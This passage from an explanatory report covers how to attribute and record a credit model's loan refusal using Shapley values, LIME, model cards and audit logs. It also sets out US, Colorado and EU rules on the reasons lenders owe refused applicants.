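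The main settings in LIME are the kernel width and the bands for numerical features. If an analyst turns off the bands, the software draws its variations around the average of the data instead of the applicant. LIME has no fixed seed by default, so the analyst needs to set one to reproduce an explanation.

### Explaining the pipeline in raw features

KernelExplainer and LIME accept any function that takes rows of data and returns predictions. An analyst can therefore write a function that takes the raw record, runs every preparation step and returns the model's score. The explanation then divides the score among the fields on the application form.

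For example, suppose low income means less than £20,000 a year, and high debt means debts of more than half a year's income. The refused applicant earns £16,000, owes £12,000 and has missed a payment. The reference applicant earns £30,000, owes £3,000 and has missed none. Leaving the missed payment aside, swapping these raw amounts gives four scores:

| Income | Debts | Features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
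| £30,000 | £3,000 | Neither problem | 10 |
| £16,000 | £3,000 | Low income | 30 |
| £30,000 | £12,000 | Neither problem | 10 |
| £16,000 | £12,000 | Low income and high debt | 60 |

Raw income adds 20 points if it is added first and 50 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 35. Raw debts add 0 if added first and 30 if added second, so their value is 15. The same calculation on the prepared features gave 27.5 for income and 22.5 for debt. Raw income gets more credit because it also determines whether £12,000 counts as a high debt. An applicant who saw only "high debt: 22.5 points" would not learn this.

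Running the whole pipeline for every coalition can be slow. CaTabRa's *Explanations* describes a faster approach, in which the software explains the final model and then passes the attributions back through the preparation steps. It leaves attributions unchanged through scaling, adds those of one-hot encoded columns into one value, and gives zero to features that the pipeline dropped. Seldon's Alibi package can also add up the attributions of encoded columns. If CaTabRa has no rule for passing attributions back through a step, it explains the whole pipeline with KernelExplainer instead.

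CaTabRa's rule for linear steps is less reliable because it splits an attribution in proportion to the size of the coefficients and ignores the person's values. Suppose the lender's pipeline calculates debt as 0.6 for large card balances plus 0.4 for many open loans, and an applicant with low income and a missed payment has only the card balances. Debt gets 13.5 points under model A when this applicant is compared with the reference applicant. CaTabRa's rule would assign 5.4 of those points to many open loans, which the applicant doesn't have. A lender that uses such a shortcut should compare some of its results with those from the wrapped pipeline.

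### Tracking runs and tracing data

Experiment tracking means saving the code, data version, settings and results every time someone trains a model. MLflow is a free program commonly used for this. *A Reproducible Log-Driven AutoML Framework for Interpretable Pipeline Optimization* (Huang and Huang, 2026) reports tests of more than 18,000 pipelines for predicting diabetes and stroke. The software saves each pipeline's preparation steps, model settings, seed, intermediate results, raw predictions and scores under a unique identifier. A reviewer can then compare the chosen pipeline's scores with those of any rejected one, which is hard if the developers kept records only of the chosen pipeline.

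Good logs don't guarantee a sound method. Huang and Huang correct a leak in an earlier version of their work, where information from outside the training data had affected the normalisation. A log would record a step like that in the same way as a correct one, so somebody still has to read the log and recognise the mistake.

Tracking covers whole runs, while data lineage follows individual records and columns back to their sources. *Instrumentation and Analysis of Native ML Pipelines via Logical Query Plans* (Grafberger, 2024) describes mlinspect, a tool that traces lineage without requiring developers to rewrite their code. It works out the sequence of operations from ordinary Python code, then labels the rows and carries the labels through joins, filters and encoding. It can also measure how each step changes the make-up of the data. If the lender's pipeline drops everyone without a payment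 history, mlinspect could show that this step removed most of the young applicants.

A companion tool, mlwhatif, changes one part of a pipeline, reruns it and reports the effect on accuracy or fairness. It saves time by reusing the steps that the variants share. Both tools depend on code that uses standard library operations, so custom calculations may be opaque to them. They also can't trace data back beyond the lender's systems. If a credit bureau attached another person's debt to the applicant's file, lineage would show that the figure came from the bureau, but only the bureau could find the original mistake.

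### Datasheets and model cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, taking the idea from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet describing their characteristics and recommended use. A datasheet describes why people created a dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what it is unsuitable for. A datasheet for the loan population should state that everyone in it with low income also has high debt.

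Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019, are short documents that describe a trained model's intended uses, the data used to train and test it, its test results for different groups of people, and its limits. Model A's card could state that the model's scores are untested for people with only one of the two problems. A loan officer who read this would know to treat a score of 30 for such a person with caution.

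Developers often leave out the parts of a model card that a reviewer most needs. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. About three-quarters of the cards had a section on training, but only about 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. More than half of the models on the site had no card. A related study of 7,433 dataset cards found that 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets had every recommended section filled in, compared with about 8% of those with no downloads.

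These figures probably overstate the documents' quality, because a section can exist and still be vague or wrong. But many of the models were hobby projects, and a bank with a validation team may do better. The neglect of limitations is still a warning for lenders. Developers can copy training details from their logs, but to describe a model's limits they have to look for cases where it fails.

### From purpose to monitoring

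A lender should start by writing down which decision the model will support and who will need an explanation. For example, it might write, "Estimate the risk on personal loans of up to £5,000, for officers who can overrule the score and applicants who may contest it." This is enough to rule out some designs. An applicant who may contest a refusal needs reasons that refer to the application form, so the developers have to keep the raw fields and be able to rerun the preparation steps.

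For each feature, the developers should record its source, when its value becomes known, and the reason for using it. The bank data in Basu's tutorial include the length of the sales call, which is closely related to whether the customer buys. Basu removed this feature because nobody knows the length before the call. Developers who choose an opaque model should also record how it compared with the best interpretable one.

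Testing should cover the explanations as well as the predictions. The developers decide in advance how much an attribution may vary between runs, then repeat the explanations with new background samples and check the leading reasons by changing the inputs. They should also compare candidate models. If two perform equally well, somebody has to choose between them, and the reason for that choice is part of the justification for every later refusal.

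An independent reviewer can then try to reproduce the scores and explanations for a few past decisions from the records alone. If the reviewer gets 21.25 points for income where the record has 13.75, the records are missing a setting. This test takes little effort and finds gaps that a reader of the documents could easily overlook.

A named person then approves the model, possibly with conditions. For example, they might require an officer to handle any applicant with only one of the two problems, since model A's scores for those applicants are guesses. When the lender releases the model, it saves the exact versions of the model and software, and a small set of test applicants with their expected scores and attributions. For the loan example, all eight combinations of the three features would be enough.

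Staff rerun these test applicants after every software update, which would reveal a changed default setting or a fault in the new version. They also need to watch for changes in who applies. The first applicants with low income but no high debt would let the lender begin to learn whether A or B predicts better for them. A new model or cutoff should go back through testing and review, even if accuracy stays the same.

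### A record for one refusal

The record below is invented, but it uses the numbers from the loan example. For each entry, the right-hand column gives a dispute that the entry could settle.

| Entry | Record for the refused applicant | Dispute it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Refused on 2 November 2026; score 70, threshold 50 | Did the lender apply the threshold in force that day? |
| Raw inputs | Income £16,000 (payslip); debts £12,000 (bureau file of 1 November); one missed payment (bureau file) | Does the debt belong to this applicant? |
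| Model version | Model A, version 1.2, with a fingerprint of the file | Did model A or its replacement, B, make the decision? |
| Preparation steps | Low income is under £20,000; high debt is over half of income; no gaps filled | Did the software treat a blank box as low income? |
| Background data | The full loan population, saved copy of 1 October | Why does another analyst get 27.5 points for income? |
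| Method | Exact Shapley values for the prepared features, absent ones filled in independently, in score points; SHAP 0.54.1 | Why does another analyst get 12.5 points each for income and debt? |
| Seed | 42, used only in the stability check | Can a reviewer draw the same samples? |
| Result | Average 37.5; income +13.75, debt +11.25, missed payment +7.5 | Did the letter match the calculation? |
| Stability check | Five samples of 100 people: income 12.1–15.1, debt 9.9–12.4, missed payment 7.1–7.9; same order each time | Did the lender get this order by chance? |
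| Changed inputs | No missed payment: 60, refuse. No high debt: 40, grant | Would the lender have refused without the missed payment? |
| Known limits | Nobody in the data has low income without high debt; model B fits equally well | Did the lender promise that clearing the debt would always work? |
| Review | Names of the reviewer and approver, with dates | Who accepted these limits, and when? |

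A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, so changing the file changes the code. The record also needs the saved background data, because a seed isn't always enough to recreate an explanation. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed they set for KernelSHAP's coalition sampling had no effect. They recommend reporting how the explanation varies over repeated runs instead of presenting a single run as the answer. With only three features, the lender can compute every coalition, so the seed affects only the choice of background samples.

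Even a complete record provides little evidence about the world outside the lender's systems. It shows that model A gave the applicant a score of 70, but not that the applicant would have defaulted or that high debt makes people default. If the bureau's figure is wrong, the record preserves the error along with its source. The record also doesn't show that the loan officer relied on these reasons, unless the officer wrote down their own reasons before seeing the score.

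A record can also be selective. A lender could run several methods, keep the one that gave income and debt the most acceptable shares, and document only that run. Every entry would be true and reproducible. The best protection is to fix the method, background data and number of runs before the first application arrives, and to log every run, including unused ones.

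## Reasons owed to applicants and regulators

A refused applicant usually sees only a letter, even if the lender keeps a full record of the decision. US and EU law set minimum standards for what refused applicants can learn, and bank supervisors now ask lenders how they use AI to make these decisions.

### From attributions to a refusal letter

US lenders usually explain refusals with reason codes, which are standard short statements of the main reasons. Software can choose the codes by computing attributions, discarding those of features that lowered the risk, adding up the rest by reason, and ranking the totals. It then matches the highest totals to sentences. The table shows the result for the refused applicant under model A, with the full population as background data. The sentences come from a sample form in Regulation B, the US rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA).

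| Rank | Feature | Points | Reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low income | 13.75 | Income insufficient for amount of credit requested |
| 2 | High debt | 11.25 | Excessive obligations in relation to income |
| 3 | Missed payment | 7.5 | Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others |

Grouping can change the order of the reasons. If the lender splits the debt score's points into 6.75 for card balances and 4.5 for open loans, the missed payment moves up to second place. A single "affordability" code covering income and debt would rank first, but the applicant wouldn't learn whether debt had counted.

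The last step can also go wrong. If the applicant left the income box empty and the software filled in a low figure, the prepared data will lead to the reason "income insufficient". The sample form lists a more accurate reason, "unable to verify income", but the software can select it only if it has a record that the figure was filled in.

The order also depends on the comparison group. Regulation B's official commentary describes two acceptable ways to find the main reasons for a low credit score. A lender can compare the applicant, factor by factor, with all applicants or with those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The commentary also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results. The comparison is simple for a traditional scorecard, which gives separate points for each factor. FinRegLab (2026), a US research organisation, lists capturing "context-specific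 relationships" as a benefit of machine learning, but these relationships make the points hard to separate. For example, Model A includes an interaction between income and debt, so the lender needs a method such as Shapley values to divide its effect between the two factors.

| Comparison group under model A | Low income | High debt | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 13.75 | 11.25 | 7.5 |
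| Approved applicants nearest the threshold (risk of 20) | 27.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| The same, after a few new applicants get loans with a risk of 40 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

In the second row, the approved applicants nearest the threshold have also missed a payment, so the letter no longer lists the missed payment as a reason. In the third row, a few hypothetical applicants have low income and a missed payment but no high debt. They score 40, get loans and become the new comparison group. High debt is then the only reason for the refusal, although neither the model nor the refused applicant has changed. Income would still come first in a comparison with all applicants. This is another reason for a lender to fix its comparison group in advance.

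Under model A, an applicant could secure the loan either by earning more or by clearing the high debt, which may be easier. A ranked list of reasons can't show this, and the applicant may assume that the first reason is the first thing to fix. A lender that wants to help therefore has to say separately which changes would have altered the decision.

### The duty to give specific reasons in the United States

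Under Regulation B, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. The reasons must be the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. The regulation's official commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

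The reasons must also relate to factors that the lender scored, so the choice of how to fill in absent features has legal consequences. Conditioning on the known features attributes part of model B's prediction to debt, which model B never uses, so a letter based on those attributions would seem to break the rule. Filling in absent features independently avoids this problem.

The commentary requires the lender to disclose a principal reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness. Its example is the age of a car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The US duty therefore requires the lender to disclose what the model used, but not to justify using it.

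The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, applied these requirements to complex algorithms in circulars published in 2022 and 2023. The duty doesn't depend on the circulars, which interpreted the existing statute and regulation. Better Markets (2026), a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made the same point to members of Congress in August. It wants regulators to reject the argument that a complex model excuses a lender from giving accurate reasons.

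If the reason came from a credit bureau's report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties. The lender must identify the company that supplied the report, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes, and the applicant can then dispute the entry with that company. The applicant's rights depend on how the lender obtained the information. These duties can apply to a rent history that the lender bought from a reporting company, but may not apply if the same history came from bank statements that the applicant uploaded.

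### Federal guidance in December 2026

The requirements for refusal letters are binding law, but US bank regulators address model management mainly through guidance. The current guidance for ordinary models is *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The OCC issued it on 17 April with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and the three agencies rescinded their earlier guidance. The Federal Reserve calls the new document SR 26-2. According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, it replaced SR 11-7, which banks had followed since 2011.

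FindKnowDo's *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models* explains that the April guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and sets no enforceable standards. The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can act on its own, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving".

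The OCC addressed part of this gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, along with their rapidly advancing capabilities, rather than machines that surpass people (OCC, 2026). The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems, while the April guidance continues to apply to other models. One refusal could involve both documents if a language model writes the letters. The lender would manage model A under the April guidance, and the examiner would use the November framework for the language model.

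The OCC framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and calls for examiners to focus more on the consequences of a failure than on how sophisticated the technology is. This is sensible for refusal letters, because even a simple program could mislead thousands of people by attaching the wrong sentence to each reason. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the framework creates no new requirements and leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged, although it acknowledges that opaque systems can make an outcome harder to explain.

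Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report, writes that the OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine bank examination but have not required specific practices. In November the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in unfair lending. PYMNTS links the warning to Michael Barr, a Fed governor. The warning doesn't change the law, but it suggests that lenders should test such records for links to protected traits before using them as reasons.

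Better Markets thinks the OCC's framework does too little for borrowers. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's three main criticisms: the framework ignores the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, omits the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible, and is inconsistent about whether AI is a separate category of risk. The article relies entirely on the group's statement.

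The first criticism describes the framework fairly, but applicants already have a right to specific reasons under ECOA. They have no assurance, however, that an examiner will check those reasons against the model. The second is overstated, since the framework includes a governance component. But in Morrison Foerster's summary, boards "may" identify accountable executives, which is weaker than the firm statement of responsibility that Better Markets wants. The third has some basis, because the framework tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category and doesn't require banks to define a separate appetite for its risks. The governance component does suggest, though, that boards may set one.

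Better Markets also wants lenders to explain every adverse credit decision that involves AI, and wants independent auditors to examine lending models. The audit proposal would add more, because an auditor could run the model and check whether the reasons in lenders' letters are true.

### Colorado's law from January 2027

Colorado gives refused applicants rights that go beyond a list of reasons. In 2024 it passed what the legal blog Byte Back (2026) calls the country's first comprehensive state AI law. In May 2026 the state replaced that law's main provisions with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new act covers technology that "materially influences" important decisions in lending, employment, housing, insurance and several other areas. A risk score that leads to refusal at 50 clearly meets that test. A short formula isn't automatically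 exempt, because the act excludes spreadsheets only if they don't use machine learning and a person has to analyse them.

The lender must tell people before it uses such technology, though a prominent public notice is enough. After a refusal, it has 30 days to describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language. It must also explain the applicant's rights and how to request more information, including the system's name and version and the types and sources of personal data it used.

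The applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a person reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Removing a debt that belongs to someone else would secure the loan under model A but not under model B. The act doesn't require a lender to correct a score or prediction itself, so an applicant can't use this right to argue that model B is bad.

Under the act's definition of human review, the reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the decision, consider the primary evidence, and know the system's limits and the principal factors behind its output. The reviewer also must not simply default to that output, which is the hardest condition to check. In the fraud-detection study by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, some explanations made people more confident without reliably making them more accurate, so a reviewer could read the factors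 carefully and still follow a wrong score.

Lenders must keep the records needed to show compliance, which may include the system's version, for at least three years. They may withhold trade secrets if they tell the applicant they are doing so. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties and consumer rights, so an applicant whose letter is inadequate can complain but can't sue under the act.

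A lender can use a single letter for state and federal law if its ECOA notice also meets Colorado's requirements. The three sentences chosen for model A would not meet those requirements alone. The lender would also have to state that an automated system influenced the decision, and explain how to get more information, correct the data and request a review.

The act leaves many details to rules. The Colorado Attorney General's office published a draft on 11 August and invited comments until 26 October (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, the draft required lenders to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome and treated general references to "internal policies" as insufficient. This would go further than the act, which requires only a description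 of the decision and the technology's role in it, and would bring Colorado close to Regulation B.

PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that Colorado had adopted its AI rules. The rules count loan servicing and debt collection as financial services, so they can affect existing borrowers as well as applicants. They also specify when a company can decline a request for human review.

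### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

*The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes the leading European case on explanations. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit as too weak. CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached this result. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court ruled, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had neither provided this information nor adequately explained why it couldn't.

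A court in Vienna then had to decide what the company must hand over, and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, so that they can challenge the decision.

Disclosing the algorithm or describing every step of the calculation isn't enough, because the GDPR requires information in a concise and intelligible form, and most people could learn little from a complex formula. The Court suggested that a company might tell the person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court offered it as one suitable approach, not a requirement.

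A lender that sent the applicant only "10 + 20I + 15D + 10M + 15ID" would therefore fail, although the formula is short and complete. It could do much better with the following statement:

> We used your income of £16,000, your debts of £12,000 and one missed payment. We treat income below £20,000 as low and debts above half of income as high. Together, these two problems put you above our limit. If your debts had been £8,000 or less, we would have offered you the loan.

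The £8,000 is half the applicant's income, the most they could owe without having a high debt. The statement is true under model A, but under model B its last two sentences would be false, and the lender would not have described the principles it actually applied. The legal standard therefore requires fidelity, and a plausible explanation that doesn't match the model would not meet it.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much to disclose. It also ruled that national laws cannot deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved. In Colorado, the lender itself decides what to withhold and only has to tell the applicant that it has done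 so.

How much to disclose depends on what the person asks for. If a credit bureau's debt score gives card balances a weight of 0.6, the exact weight may deserve protection. It is harder to justify hiding the fact that card balances counted against the applicant, who needs it to find a mistake in their file. A few statements of what the result would be with different data reveal little about a large model, but the results for all eight combinations of features would reveal model A completely.

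The GDPR right generally applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role. A lender therefore can't avoid the rules just by having an officer confirm whatever the score implies.

### Newer European rights and the AI Act

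Two newer laws add to the GDPR right:

| Law | Decisions it covers | What the person can obtain | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic, significance and likely consequences | In force since 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation, human intervention, a chance to respond and a review | Applies from 20 November 2026 |
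| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, with legal or similarly significant adverse effects | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably of practical use from 2 December 2027 |

The Consumer Credit Directive is the most useful of the three for loan applicants, because it applies when automated processing is involved, even if an officer makes the final decision. The lender's explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Countries implement the directive through their own laws, so the details can differ between them.

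The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only high-risk systems, so applicants probably can't rely on it before December 2027. Even then, it applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right, so many loan applicants will still use the GDPR or the directive.

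The Act's documentation duties mainly serve regulators. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a provider must document the system's general logic, its main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data and the test results. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years. The system must also log events automatically, and the provider must give lenders instructions that help them interpret the system's output.

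The Act requires lenders to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if other law requires it. Six months is short for a dispute over a loan, and the logs may not include the background data behind the reasons in a letter. A lender that wants to defend those reasons would need to keep the logs longer and save any background data they omit.

### Whether reasons help people challenge a refusal

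SmarterArticles argues that a company can meet all these requirements with explanations that are technically correct but nearly useless to the person who receives them. It draws on several papers from 2026. Górski calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction" and thinks consumers need justification more than technical detail. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber find in a review that most research meant to connect the law with explainable AI fails to do so. Three researchers in Germany argue that popular explanation methods can't show whether a decision was wrong.

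The last argument is right about attributions, which would be the same whether or not the applicant would have repaid the loan. In a refusal letter, a lender can also leave out what the applicant most needs to know. An applicant who earns £19,900 could be told "income insufficient" and never learn that another £100 would have taken them over the cutoff.

The opposing view is that people can't dispute a reason they have never seen. Someone who learns that high debt led to a refusal can ask for the credit file and discover that the debt belongs to another person. They can do this without understanding Shapley values or knowing whether the model predicts well. *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (International Banker, 2026) likewise treats the ability to challenge refusals as crucial because credit models can make mistakes.

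Much of the disagreement is about what a challenge involves:

| The applicant's complaint | Can a typical list of reasons reveal the problem? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The debt belongs to someone else | Yes, if it names debt and the bureau | The credit file |
| The software treated a blank box as low income | Only if the reason refers to the original form | The record of data preparation |
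| The letter blames debt, but the lender used model B | No | A rerun of the model without the debt |
| The income cutoff is unreasonable | No | The lender's case for the cutoff and its repayment data |
| Income stands in for a protected trait | No | Refusal and repayment rates for different groups |

Reasons are therefore most useful for challenging factual errors. A wrong entry in a credit file can decide a loan, and the applicant may be the only person able to recognise it, so calling the reasons a fiction goes too far. But they give little help to someone who accepts the facts and objects to the model or the lender's policy. Telling applicants what would have changed the decision helps a little more, since it can reveal a cutoff, but it doesn't show whether the cutoff is justified. None of these arguments includes data on how often applicants challenge refusals or succeed, so the practical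 value of the letters remains uncertain.

Individual explanations cannot resolve some complaints of discrimination. In the earlier example, where low income was far more common in a protected group, every refused applicant could receive the same accurate reasons, and none could see the difference in refusal rates from their own letter. Better Markets argues that comparing outcomes between groups is often the only way to detect discrimination through proxies. A regulator or auditor with access to all the lender's decisions can make that comparison.
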